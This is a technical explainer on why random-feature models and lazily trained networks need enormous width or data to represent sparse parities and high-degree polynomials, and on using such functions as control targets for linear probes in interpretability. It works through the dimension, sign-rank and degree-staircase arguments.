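# Functions that random features cannot efficiently represent, and their use as probe targets

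## Random features, lazy training and linear probes

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a string of bits, into a prediction by passing it through layers of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A final linear layer, the readout, takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Training normally adjusts all the weights. In a random-feature model, the hidden weights keep their random initial values and training fits only the readout. The outputs of the hidden units are the random features.

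Random-feature models can predict many kinds of labels, but for some functions they need an enormous number of units or examples. A network that adjusts its hidden weights can sometimes learn the same functions with far fewer. The best-known examples are parities of several bits, polynomials of high degree and functions that depend on one hidden direction in the input. Theorists study these functions because they separate networks that learn features from networks that do not. The functions are also possible test labels for linear probing, a technique used in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks.

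A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fitted to a network's internal activations to predict a label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool for examining networks. For a hidden layer with activations h, their probe computes class probabilities softmax(Wh + b), and they fit only W and b, keeping the network fixed. Many researchers have since taken high probe accuracy as a sign that a network represents the label.

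A result in the same paper makes this inference doubtful. Alain and Bengio attached probes to every stage of a small, untrained convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Test error fell from 8% to 2% going up through the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU, the function max(z, 0). A linear function of a linear function is still linear, so a random linear layer cannot help a linear probe. The improvement must therefore come from the random nonlinearities.

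Larger networks show the same effect. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fitted probes to DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained vision transformer, to recover the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The probes reached an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect prediction. Probes on the same architecture with random weights still reached 0.66 when their penalty was tuned by cross-validation. A successful probe therefore does not show, on its own, that training put the information in the network. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus in the probing literature that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

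### The random-feature model

Let the input x have d coordinates, and let s be a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The random-feature model with N features is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

The modeler draws each weight vector wᵢ and bias bᵢ at random from a chosen distribution, freezes them, and fits the readout weights aᵢ to data. In an untrained network with one hidden layer, the activations are the numbers s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). A linear probe on that layer is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, which one extra feature can supply, so the probe is a random-feature model. In a deeper untrained network, the features are still fixed random functions of x, but they share the random weights of the layers below, so results for independently drawn features do not automatically apply.

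*Additive function approximation in the brain* (2019) traces the use of fixed random weights back to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 model of the retina. The modern form dates from 2007, when Rahimi and Recht used random features to speed up kernel methods in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. Every such kernel is the inner product of the two inputs' features, which may be infinite in number. Rahimi and Recht replaced these features with a finite random set.

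Their construction takes a kernel that depends only on the difference x − y. For each random direction w it uses two features, cos(w·x) and sin(w·x). The inner product of this pair at x with the same pair at y is

cos(w·x)cos(w·y) + sin(w·x)sin(w·y) = cos(w·(x − y)).

If the distribution of w is the Fourier transform of the kernel, the average of the right-hand side over w equals k(x − y). An average over D random directions therefore approximates the kernel. For any given pair of inputs, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−Dε²/2). With 1,000 directions and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1.3%.

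Random Fourier features did well on some datasets and badly on others. On Adult, a set of census records, 500 features gave a test error of 14.9%, against 15.1% for an exact kernel classifier. On Forest Cover, 5,000 features gave 11.6%, against 2.2% for the exact classifier. A different kind of random feature, which records which cell of a randomly placed grid the input falls into, also reached 2.2% on Forest Cover, so a label can be hard for one family of random features and easy for another.

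### Kernels as the limit of infinite width

The link also runs in the other direction, from features to kernels. Suppose a researcher fits the readout by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The resulting predictions depend on the features only through their average product,

k_N(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) s(wᵢ·y + bᵢ).

As N grows, this average converges to its expectation, a fixed kernel, by the law of large numbers. An infinitely wide random layer with a ridge-regression readout is therefore a kernel method. For ReLU units without biases, with standard Gaussian weights and inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel is [(π − φ)cos φ + sin φ]/2π, where φ is the angle between x and y. Because this kernel depends only on φ, no direction in input space is special.

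Such a method is suited to functions of the form f(x) = ∫ a(w) s(w·x) dμ(w), where μ is the distribution of the random weights and the average of a(w)² is finite. The square root of the smallest possible average is the function's norm in the kernel's function space, and it corresponds to readout size at infinite width. Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2018), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, point out that when the random weights have a continuous density, this space does not contain a single ReLU unit with a fixed weight vector. Random features can only approximate that unit, although it is among the simplest functions a trained network could compute.

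### The tangent kernel and lazy training

A network that trains all its weights can also behave like a kernel method. Write θ for the full list of weights and θ₀ for their initial values. If training moves the weights only a little, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is nonlinear in x but linear in θ, so training means fitting a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(θ₀, x). The inner product of these features at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, as the hidden layers of a suitably scaled network become infinitely wide, it converges to a fixed limit at initialization and stays there throughout training.

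For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is s(wᵢ·x), which is the ordinary random feature. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢ s′(wᵢ·x)x, which adds d features for each unit. The tangent model therefore has N(d + 1) features, compared with N for a readout of the hidden layer, but the initial random weights still determine all of them.

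Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this regime lazy training and showed that its essential cause is the scale of the model's output, not great width. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the target, and the gradient features barely change in the process. Over a fixed training time, the weights travel a distance of order 1/α, and the predictions of the true and linearized models differ by an amount of the same order. Width matters because the usual conventions scale the output by a factor that depends on the number of hidden units, N. Dividing the sum over hidden units by √N leads to lazy training as N grows, whereas dividing it by N leaves the hidden weights free to move.

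Lazy training greatly reduced test accuracy when Chizat and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% in ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, and a widened ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. Not all of this gap reflects a limit on what fixed features can express. The lazy VGG-11 reached only 61.0% on its training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned fitting problem, and an earlier method that used random features of a different design had reached 84.2% on the same task.

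Probing distinguishes trained from untrained networks less clearly in the lazy regime. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer of a lazily trained network has the same accuracy as the kernel classifier. Jacot and colleagues note that the change in each hidden unit shrinks as the layer widens, but the changes remain significant taken together. Each unit in the final hidden layer can therefore look almost random while the readout still extracts the label from many small shifts.

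### Two bases for measuring complexity

Theorists measure how complicated a label is by expanding it in a basis suited to the input distribution. Two such bases cover most of the known hardness results.

For inputs made of d independent fair bits, each +1 or −1, the basis consists of products of bits. Every subset of the bits gives one product, and the empty subset gives the constant 1, so there are 2^d products in all. Two different products are uncorrelated. When one multiplies them, at least one bit is left without a partner, and its average is zero. Since each product also squares to 1, every function of d bits is a unique weighted sum of these products, and the squared weights add up to the function's average square. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

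maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The majority function of three bits has degree 3, meaning that its largest term multiplies three variables together. Three quarters of its squared weight is on single bits, so a linear readout of the raw input explains three quarters of its variance. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has the same degree, but all its weight is on one product. It therefore has zero correlation with every single bit and every pair, and a linear readout of the raw input explains none of its variance. For two bits, parity is the XOR function.

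For Gaussian inputs the corresponding basis is the Hermite polynomials. In one variable z with mean 0 and variance 1, the first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The average product of any two different ones is again zero. A small example is

z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z.

When z is a standard Gaussian variable, z³ has a variance of 15, of which 9 comes from its linear part, 3z. Subtracting that part leaves z³ − 3z, which is uncorrelated with z, so a linear readout of z cannot predict it at all. This difference matters a great deal for functions of one hidden direction.

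In several dimensions, the basis consists of products of one-variable Hermite polynomials in separate coordinates. A function of a single direction spreads over many terms of the same degree. For example, if z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two axes, then z² − 1 = ½(x₁² − 1) + ½(x₂² − 1) + x₁x₂. Each term on the right has degree 2, and the last is the Gaussian counterpart of XOR.

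### Universality and the three kinds of cost

Enough random features can approximate any of these functions as closely as desired. Sun and colleagues proved this for ReLU features whose weights are drawn from a sphere, or any ellipsoid, centered at the origin. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance, enough of these features will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, have a readout whose mean squared error is below the tolerance. Any claim that random features "cannot" represent a label is therefore about the resources required. For example, if the inputs are d bits, there are only 2^d possible inputs, so 2^d linearly independent features can reproduce every label exactly, but with 30 bits that means more than a billion features.

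Easy targets can require very few random features. Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation in which two hidden coordinates passed through a bank of random cosines and then an untrained ReLU network. A linear readout recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. That target was smooth and two-dimensional, so the result does not show that a similar width would be enough for a function of many variables.

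"Efficient" can refer to the number of features N, the size of the readout weights or the number of training examples m. In 2008 Rahimi and Recht brought all three into one theorem, in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*. They considered targets of the form f(x) = ∫ α(w)φ(x; w)dw, where φ is a feature with values between −1 and 1, and required |α(w)| to be at most C times p(w), the density from which the random weights come. The constant C measures how heavily the target leans on features that rarely come up in the draw. With high probability, the fitted model's expected loss exceeds the best achievable in this class by at most a constant times

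C(1/√m + 1/√N).

The N part of the bound comes from a sampling argument. When w is drawn from p, the function α(w)φ(x; w)/p(w) has expected value f, and its size never exceeds C. The mean of N independent draws therefore lies within about C/√N of f, and this mean is a random-feature model with readout weights no larger than C/N. *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation* (2025) proves the matching rate, a mean squared error of order 1/N, for a broader class of random networks.

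The theorem guarantees an excess loss of at most ε with on the order of (C/ε)² features and as many examples, so a target with ten times the C needs a hundred times as many of both for the same guarantee. This is only an upper bound, so a target with a large C may still be learnable with fewer. Showing that a label is hard requires a lower bound that holds for every choice of readout weights.

The size of the readout weights matters in practice as well as in proofs. Large weights that nearly cancel one another amplify noise in the activations, and a ridge penalty discourages them. With a fixed penalty, probes on the untrained vision transformer had an average R² of only 0.33. Its random features varied less than the trained ones, so they needed larger readout weights, which the fixed penalty penalized more heavily. Tuning the penalty doubled the score without changing the features. The number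 of training examples also matters, because a probe with at least as many independent features as training examples can fit any labels, including random ones. A label therefore counts as decodable only if the probe predicts it on held-out inputs, and as hard only relative to a stated width, sample size and input distribution.

Representing a function is also different from learning it. XOR needs only two ReLU units, since x₁x₂ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(−x₁ − x₂, 0) − 1. A parity of k bits depends only on their sum, so roughly k units applied to this sum are enough. A small network can therefore represent any sparse parity if its weights select the right k bits. With 50 bits and k = 5 there are 2,118,760 possible choices, and random features are drawn before the label's five bits are known.

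## Why a limited set of fixed features misses most parities

A short argument from linear algebra shows that 10,000 fixed features can predict only a small fraction of these 2,118,760 parities well. The argument holds for any nonlinearity, network depth and readout weight size. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a general version based on a 1993 lemma by Andrew Barron, and notes that the idea has recurred several times since.

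### The dimension argument

The inputs x are d independent fair bits, each ±1. The inner product of two functions is the average of their product, ⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x)g(x)], so the squared length of f is its average square, ⟨f, f⟩. The parity χ_S is the product of the bits in a set S. There are C(d,k) parities of k bits, one for each way to choose k bits out of d. They are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular.

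Now fix N features. The functions that a linear readout can produce from them form a space W, whose dimension r is at most N. Pick an orthonormal basis u₁, …, u_r of W. The best approximation to χ_S within W is its projection p_S, with squared length

‖p_S‖² = Σⱼ ⟨uⱼ, χ_S⟩².

By Pythagoras's theorem, the mean squared error of this best readout is 1 − ‖p_S‖². Since a parity has variance 1, ‖p_S‖² is the readout's R², the share of the parity's variance that it explains.

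Adding up over all parities of k bits, and exchanging the order of the two sums, gives

Σ_S ‖p_S‖² = Σⱼ Σ_S ⟨uⱼ, χ_S⟩² ≤ Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² = r ≤ N.

The middle step uses Bessel's inequality, by which the squared inner products of a function with an orthonormal set sum to at most the function's squared length. Dividing by the number of parities gives an average share of variance explained of at most N/C(d,k).

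For d = 50, k = 5 and N = 10,000, the bound is 10,000/2,118,760, or about 0.47%. Explaining half the variance on average would take at least 1,059,380 features. An intercept does not help, because the constant function is uncorrelated with every parity. More data does not help either, because the bound applies to the best possible readout.

The fractions of variance that N features explain, summed over all the parities, total at most N. Ten thousand features could themselves be parities of five bits, in which case they would explain those 10,000 labels completely and the other 2,108,760 not at all. They could also explain a small fraction of the variance of many parities. Either way, they can explain half or more of the variance for at most 20,000 parities, which is less than 1% of the total. Hsu points out that the bound becomes an equality when the targets form a complete basis, as all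 2^d parities do. The fractions explained by any N linearly independent features therefore sum to exactly N over the full set of parities, and a different nonlinearity can only shift explained variance from some parities to others. Which parities the features explain depends largely on degree. There are only 1,225 parities of two bits out of 50, so the bound does not rule out 10,000 features that explain them all.

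Hsu's theorem also covers targets that are only nearly uncorrelated. For M targets φᵢ of length 1 and an average squared error of ε, the number of features must be at least

M(1 − ε) / (1 + √(Σ_{i≠j} ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩²)).

In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) used a related bound to study single ReLU units on Gaussian inputs. They proved that approximating every unit whose weights are polynomially bounded takes a number of random features exponential in d. An earlier theorem by Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir had left open whether fewer features could suffice with enormous readout weights.

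### From the average to one chosen parity

An average over two million parities can include some easy ones, and the experimenter might choose one of those. For ordinary random features, a symmetry argument rules this out in expectation. Suppose the modeler draws all the coordinates of each weight vector independently from the same distribution. Swapping two input bits then has the same effect as swapping two weights, so it changes neither the distribution of the features nor that of the uniform input bits. A series of swaps can turn any set of k bits into any other, so the expected value of ‖p_S‖² over the random draw is the same for every S of size k. These C(d,k) expected values add up to at most N, so each is at most N/C(d,k).

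When the target is the product of the first five of 50 bits, a random layer of 10,000 units explains at most 0.47% of the target's variance in expectation. The probability that a particular draw of the layer explains 10% or more is below 5%.

Hsu's theorem allows W to be random. *On the approximation power of two-layer networks of random ReLUs* (Hsu, 2021) defines random ReLU networks in this form, as the span of r randomly drawn units. The units need not be independent, so the same bound holds for deeper layers of an untrained fully connected network, where the features share random weights and N is the width of the probed layer. It also holds for tangent features, but a network with 50 inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 units has 510,000 of them, which raises the bound to 24%. Convolutional networks treat neighboring inputs differently from distant ones, so only the bound on the average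 over parities is guaranteed for them.

The bound does not limit how well features can represent a label they were chosen to fit. A single feature equal to x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ explains that parity completely, but raises the average fraction explained over all parities of five bits by less than one part in two million. Training that uses the labels to adjust hidden weights can also avoid the bound, because the proof requires a space W that does not depend on the target, and feature learning makes W depend on it.

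### Counting training examples instead of features

Very wide layers face a second limit, set by the size of the training set. A kernel method fitted to n examples predicts with a function of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

The labels affect only the coefficients αᵢ, so the predictor always lies in the span of the n functions k(·, xᵢ), and n takes the place of N in the argument. Hsu concludes that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)C(d,k) examples to guarantee a mean squared error of ε on every parity of k bits. For five bits out of 50 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.9 million examples. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so it also holds for infinitely wide random layers and for the neural tangent kernel.

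Both limits apply to a probe fitted by ridge regression. Any part of the readout vector that is perpendicular to all the training activations makes the vector longer without changing the training predictions, so the penalty removes it. The fitted readout vector is therefore a combination of the n training activation vectors. With 10,000 units and 2,000 training examples, a ridge probe can explain on average at most 2,000/2,118,760 of a five-bit parity's variance, or about 0.09%.

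Kamath and colleagues extend this reasoning to any rule that trades training loss against the Euclidean length of the readout vector. They exclude rules that penalize the sum of absolute weights, which can be much more powerful. With one feature for each candidate label, such a rule can learn any finite set of labels, but this differs little from searching through the labels directly.

Choosing the training inputs cleverly does not help a kernel method if the choice does not depend on the labels, though it greatly helps other methods. For example, an unknown parity over a subset of 50 bits can be identified from the labels of the 50 inputs in which one bit is −1 and the rest are +1, because the label is −1 exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the parity. A kernel predictor fitted to the same 50 examples explains at most 0.0024% of the variance, averaged over the five-bit parities.

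### Accuracy, sign-rank and margins

Researchers usually score probes for yes-or-no labels by accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the readout. The dimension argument bounds squared error, and a readout can have a large squared error while getting every sign right.

In one example, 1,000 inputs are spaced evenly around a circle, and each of 1,000 labelings marks a different input as +1 and the rest as −1. Two features, the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, are enough with an intercept to classify every labeling perfectly, because a straight line can separate any single point from the others. Yet the best linear readout explains only 2/999 of each labeling's variance, about 0.2%. Perfect classification requires extreme precision, since the line must pass through a gap about 0.00002 times the radius.

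We can use sign-rank to test whether a few well-designed features could work in the same way for parities. A set of labels can be written as a table M of +1s and −1s, with a row for each label and a column for each input. The sign-rank of M is the smallest number of features from which linear readouts can reproduce the sign of every entry. In 2002 Jürgen Forster published a proof that an n × n table M has sign-rank at least n/‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector.

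Hardt and Vijayaraghavan give a compact proof in *Mathematical Methods in Theoretical CS Lecture 6*. The proof assumes that q features are enough, so each row has a readout vector a in q dimensions and each column has a feature vector b, with the sign of a·b equal to the table's entry M_{ab}. A linear change of coordinates, followed by rescaling, preserves all the signs, gives every vector length 1 and spreads the readout vectors evenly over the q directions. The proof then sums M_{ab}(a·b) over the whole table.

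- Since the signs agree, the sum equals the sum of |a·b|. This is at least the sum of (a·b)², because no a·b exceeds 1 in size. The even spread makes the sum of squares exactly n²/q.
- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most n‖M‖.

Together these give q ≥ n/‖M‖. For a table with m rows and n columns, the same steps give q ≥ √(mn)/‖M‖.

Parities have perpendicular rows of length √n, so ‖M‖ = √n, the smallest possible value, and any set of m parities has sign-rank at least √m. For all 2^50 parities of 50 bits, the bound is 2^25, or about 34 million features. For the 2,118,760 parities of five bits, it is 1,456. Forster's theorem therefore does not rule out a specially designed set of 10,000 features that classifies all the five-bit parities perfectly, even though no set of 10,000 features could explain more than 0.47% of their variance on average.

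The second half of the proof also limits the margin, which is the distance between an input's feature vector and the boundary where the readout changes sign. If all feature and readout vectors have length at most 1, the product of the label and the readout's output averages at most ‖M‖/√(mn) over the table. For five-bit parities this is 1/1,456, however many features there are. A perfect classifier would therefore have outputs close to zero on most inputs, and a little noise could change their signs.

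This affects probes that penalize large weights. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf) for a label y and an output f, penalizes outputs that are wrong or too close to zero. With readout vectors of length R, its average over the five-bit parities is at least 1 − R/1,456, so an average loss of 0.1 requires R to be at least about 1,310. Kamath and colleagues cite a bound of the same square-root form. The logistic loss, which many classification probes minimize, behaves similarly. A readout that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.693, and with R = 100 the average cannot fall below 0.659.

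Many classes besides the parities are hard to fit with linear readouts. *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces* (Ben-David, Eiron and Simon, 2002) considers classes of n labelings of n inputs with a small VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class labels in every possible way. When the VC dimension is small, relatively few examples are enough to learn the class by direct search. As n grows, almost all classes with VC dimension below 20 need a number of features that grows faster than n^0.899, whereas n features, one per input, are always enough. Almost all of these classes also have very small margins, and allowing a small share of errors changes little. The proof shows that far more classes have a small VC dimension than low-dimensional linear readouts can produce, so hard classes are common, but it does not show that any particular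 class, such as the parities, is hard.

### What is known when some errors are allowed

Sign-rank requires every input to be classified correctly, but a probe can make some errors. Allowing errors can greatly reduce the number of features needed. Kamath and colleagues give a class of 2^d labels on d bits whose sign-rank is at least exponential in a constant times d^(1/4). Random features can classify any label in the class with an expected error rate of ε using only on the order of d⁴/ε features, although the construction needs features and weights with extremely large values. *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine, 2024) answers an open question from that work by giving natural classification tasks for which randomness greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed. A large sign-rank is therefore weak evidence that a probe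 with 95% accuracy is impossible.

Kamath and colleagues proved a much weaker lower bound for classification with errors than for squared error. Any feature distribution that predicts each of the d individual bits with a fixed error rate below one half needs a number of features at least proportional to d.

A strong lower bound on the number of random features needed for parities is hard to prove because it would imply a lower bound on the size of depth-2 threshold circuits. These circuits have two layers of units, each of which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. If a small circuit of this kind could compute the label from a description of both the parity and the input, then a small number of random features would classify every parity with few errors. A proof that parities need more than polynomially many features would therefore also prove that no polynomial-size depth-2 threshold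 circuit can compute the label. Complexity theorists have been unable to prove such a statement for any explicit function.

Lower bounds for these circuits have improved but remain polynomial. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, report that the best lower bounds on the number of units had stayed below n² for a decade, where n is the number of input bits. They raised the exponent to nearly 5/2. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ∘ THR and THR ∘ THR*, proved a bound close to n³ on the number of connections. Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov proved exponential bounds for the restricted case where the bottom units take majority votes, as Chattopadhyay and Mande recount in *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy*.

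Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, prove a result in the other direction, which suggests that this kind of hardness requires many uncorrelated labels. They measure a class by its statistical query dimension D, roughly the largest number of nearly uncorrelated labels it contains under any input distribution. For any way of drawing labels from the class, a suitable set of at most about D^24 random features classifies most of them accurately. For parities D is 2^d, so this bound is too large to be useful. They describe random parities as well known to be hard for random features even on average. The squared-error bound supports this description, but no one has proved it for accuracy when the design of the features is unrestricted.

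Although a lower bound is hard to prove, that is no reason to expect an ordinary random layer to be accurate. If a readout is calibrated, meaning that the label averages g among inputs with output g, its sign is correct with probability ½ + ½E|g|, which is at most ½ + ½√R². An R² of 0.47% therefore limits accuracy to 53.4%. A readout could do much better only if the sizes of its outputs were a poor guide to how often their signs are right, as in the circle example. Experimenters can check for this by reporting both R² and accuracy.

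### A five-unit network for the same label

A network whose hidden weights are free to take any value can represent a five-bit parity exactly with five ReLU units. Let t = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, which takes the values −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Flipping one bit from −1 to +1 raises t by 2 and reverses the sign of the product. The product therefore alternates between −1 and +1 as t increases, beginning with −1 at t = −5. A zigzag line through these six points has slopes that alternate between 1 and −1, and ReLU units can build it one bend at a time. Writing r(z) for max(z, 0),

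x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ = −1 + r(t + 5) − 2r(t + 3) + 2r(t + 1) − 2r(t − 1) + 2r(t − 3).

At t = 1, for example, two of the bits are −1 and the right-hand side is −1 + 6 − 8 + 4 = 1, as it should be. The same construction computes a parity of k bits with k units, one to start the line and one for each of its k − 1 bends.

In a fully connected network with 50 inputs, this solution has 250 input weights, five biases, five readout weights and one output constant, 261 numbers in all. Each unit gives weight 1 to the five relevant bits and weight 0 to the other 45, and no readout weight exceeds 2 in size. A fixed set needs more than a million features to explain half the variance on average over all parities of five of the 50 bits. The product of all 50 bits takes 50 units, while a fixed set needs at least 2^49 features, about 563 trillion, to explain half the variance on average over parities on any subset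 of the 50 bits.

The small network is consistent with the dimension argument because it represents only one parity at a time. A different parity needs different input weights, and the functions that five adjustable units can compute do not form a linear space. A fixed layer containing the five units for every possible set of five bits would have more than 10 million units, well above the minimum that the argument requires. Whether gradient descent can find the right five bits from labeled examples is a separate question.

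## How the degree of a polynomial sets the number of features needed

By the dimension argument, N features explain at most N/C(d,k) of the variance of a k-bit parity on average. Theorists have worked out precisely how close a fully connected random layer comes to this limit when inputs are evenly spread, including for targets that mix products of several degrees. The layer captures the target's terms up to a certain degree and almost nothing beyond, and each further degree requires about d times the width.

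### A staircase of degrees

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, took inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. They drew the weight vectors uniformly from all directions and allowed any readout weights and unlimited training data. Any target f splits into its best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ and a remainder f_{>ℓ}, which is uncorrelated with every such polynomial. Suppose N lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), for a fixed whole number ℓ and some small δ > 0. Then, as d grows, the mean squared error of the best readout approaches

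E[f_{>ℓ}(x)²],

apart from a term that becomes negligible next to E[f(x)²]. Plotted against log N/log d, the error is a staircase that drops near 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time by the variance of the target's part of that degree. The result holds for each individual target and not just on average over a class.

The failure above degree ℓ holds for practically any nonlinearity. Success up to degree ℓ requires a nonlinearity with a nonzero Hermite coefficient at every degree from 0 to ℓ, and the plain ReLU lacks some of these. It equals z/2 + |z|/2, a linear function plus one that stays the same when x changes sign. A product of three bits changes sign with x, so a readout of one ReLU layer without biases explains none of its variance at any width. Moving the threshold away from zero by almost any amount makes the missing coefficients nonzero.

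Ghorbani and colleagues tested the theory with ReLU units that had a threshold of 0.5. For d between 20 and 100, random features did no better than a constant at predicting a quadratic function, the sum of the first half of the squared coordinates minus the sum of the second half. The tangent model learned this function but failed on a cubic one, the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. Units with weight vectors that each pointed along one coordinate axis did far better on the cubic, although choosing those directions required knowing the target.

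The tangent model's advantage on the quadratic follows from a second theorem. With N units in the same range, the tangent model fits the target up to degree ℓ + 1, because the extra factor xⱼ in each tangent feature s′(w·x)xⱼ raises the degree by one. The model has Nd of these features, so they are no more efficient individually, and with an equal number of fitted parameters the two models reach the same degree.

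### The same staircase for training examples

For a kernel method, the number of examples n again takes the place of N. If the kernel depends only on the inner product of its inputs, the predictor is a random-feature model whose weight vectors are the training inputs. These are also uniform on the sphere, so the same lower bound applies. When n is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), no such method can capture any part of the target above degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression captures the part up to degree ℓ, even with a penalty close to zero.

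The bound also covers the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth, if their initial weights are independent Gaussians. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, all these methods need nearly d³ examples to beat a constant prediction. With d = 100 inputs, that is about a million examples, although the target depends on only one input.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, proved that the smaller of N, the number of features, and n, the number of training examples, determines the highest degree a probe can fit, provided that the two differ by a factor of at least a small power of the input dimension d. Once a layer has many more units than there are training examples, adding units barely reduces the error. In a simulation with d = 50, the target had 40% of its variance at degree 1, 40% at degree 2, and 10% each at degrees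 3 and 4. The error stayed clearly above zero even with N and n both near 50³, or 125,000. According to the theory, removing it would take well over 50⁴ (about 6 million) units and as many examples. The error also rose to a sharp peak where N and n were about equal.

Mei and colleagues extended the result from the sphere to independent fair bits, so that it covers parities. When the target is the majority vote of three bits and the smaller of N and n lies between d and d², the model recovers only the linear part, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). This part accounts for three quarters of the target's variance, and its sign equals the majority on every input, so a classifier can be nearly perfect without the cubic term. A label with a high-degree component is therefore not always hard to classify, but a parity is hard in this setting because it has no low-degree part.

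### Why each degree costs another factor of d

The cause is a fixed total that a unit divides among more and more functions as the degree rises. Let the inputs be fair bits, and suppose, as Mei and colleagues do, that the weights are random signs. A unit s(w·x/√d) treats all positions alike, so its expansion in parities has the form

s(w·x/√d) = Σₖ cₖ Σ_{|S|=k} χ_S(w) χ_S(x).

The unit's correlation with a k-bit parity is thus cₖ or −cₖ, whichever k bits one chooses. Now scale the unit so that its average square is 1. Its squared coefficients then add up to 1:

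Σₖ C(d,k) cₖ² = 1.

Each cₖ² is therefore at most 1/C(d,k), or about k!/d^k for fixed k and large d.

These numbers are also the eigenvalues of the kernel. Averaging the product s(w·x/√d)s(w·y/√d) over the random signs w removes every cross term between two different parities, which leaves

k(x, y) = Σₖ cₖ² Σ_{|S|=k} χ_S(x) χ_S(y).

An eigenvalue measures how much of a function the kernel contains. Kernel ridge regression on n examples recovers a component with eigenvalue μ up to a factor of roughly

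nμ/(nμ + γ).

The constant γ is the ridge penalty plus the sum of the eigenvalues at degrees too high to learn. These eigenvalues act as an extra penalty even when the ridge penalty is zero. With μ of order d^(−k) and γ of order 1, the factor rises from close to 0 when n is far below d^k to close to 1 when n is far above it, which is the step in the staircase.

For the number of features, an explicit readout shows that a width of order d^k is also enough. Give unit i the readout weight χ_S(wᵢ)/(N cₖ). Its expected contribution is χ_S(x)/N, so the readout equals the desired parity on average. The mean squared error is (1/cₖ² − 1)/N. If pₖ is the share of the unit's average square at degree k, then cₖ² = pₖ/C(d,k), and the error is less than

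C(d,k)/(pₖN).

The width must be at least of order C(d,k) by the dimension argument, and a large multiple of C(d,k)/pₖ is enough with this readout. The factor pₖ depends on the nonlinearity but hardly on d.

ReLU units have small shares at higher degrees. Rescaled so that it equals 1 for identical inputs, the ReLU kernel for Gaussian weights is

κ(u) ≈ 0.318 + 0.5u + 0.159u² + 0.013u⁴ + …,

where u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. In high dimensions, the coefficient of uᵏ is very nearly the share pₖ. Half of the total is linear, 16% is quadratic, none is cubic and 1.3% has degree 4. With 100 bits, the eigenvalue is about 0.005 for a single bit, 0.00003 for a product of two and 0.000000003 for a product of four.

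### Counting products of 100 variables

The table below gives the number of products at each degree for 100 input bits, and the highest share of variance that a random layer can explain in expectation. An actual layer explains less because its units also respond to products of other degrees.

| Label | Number of such products | Ceiling at 1,000 units | Ceiling at 4,096 units | Ceiling at 100,000 units |
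|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 2 bits | 4,950 | 20% | 83% | 100% |
| Product of 3 bits | 161,700 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 62% |
| Product of 4 bits | 3,921,225 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

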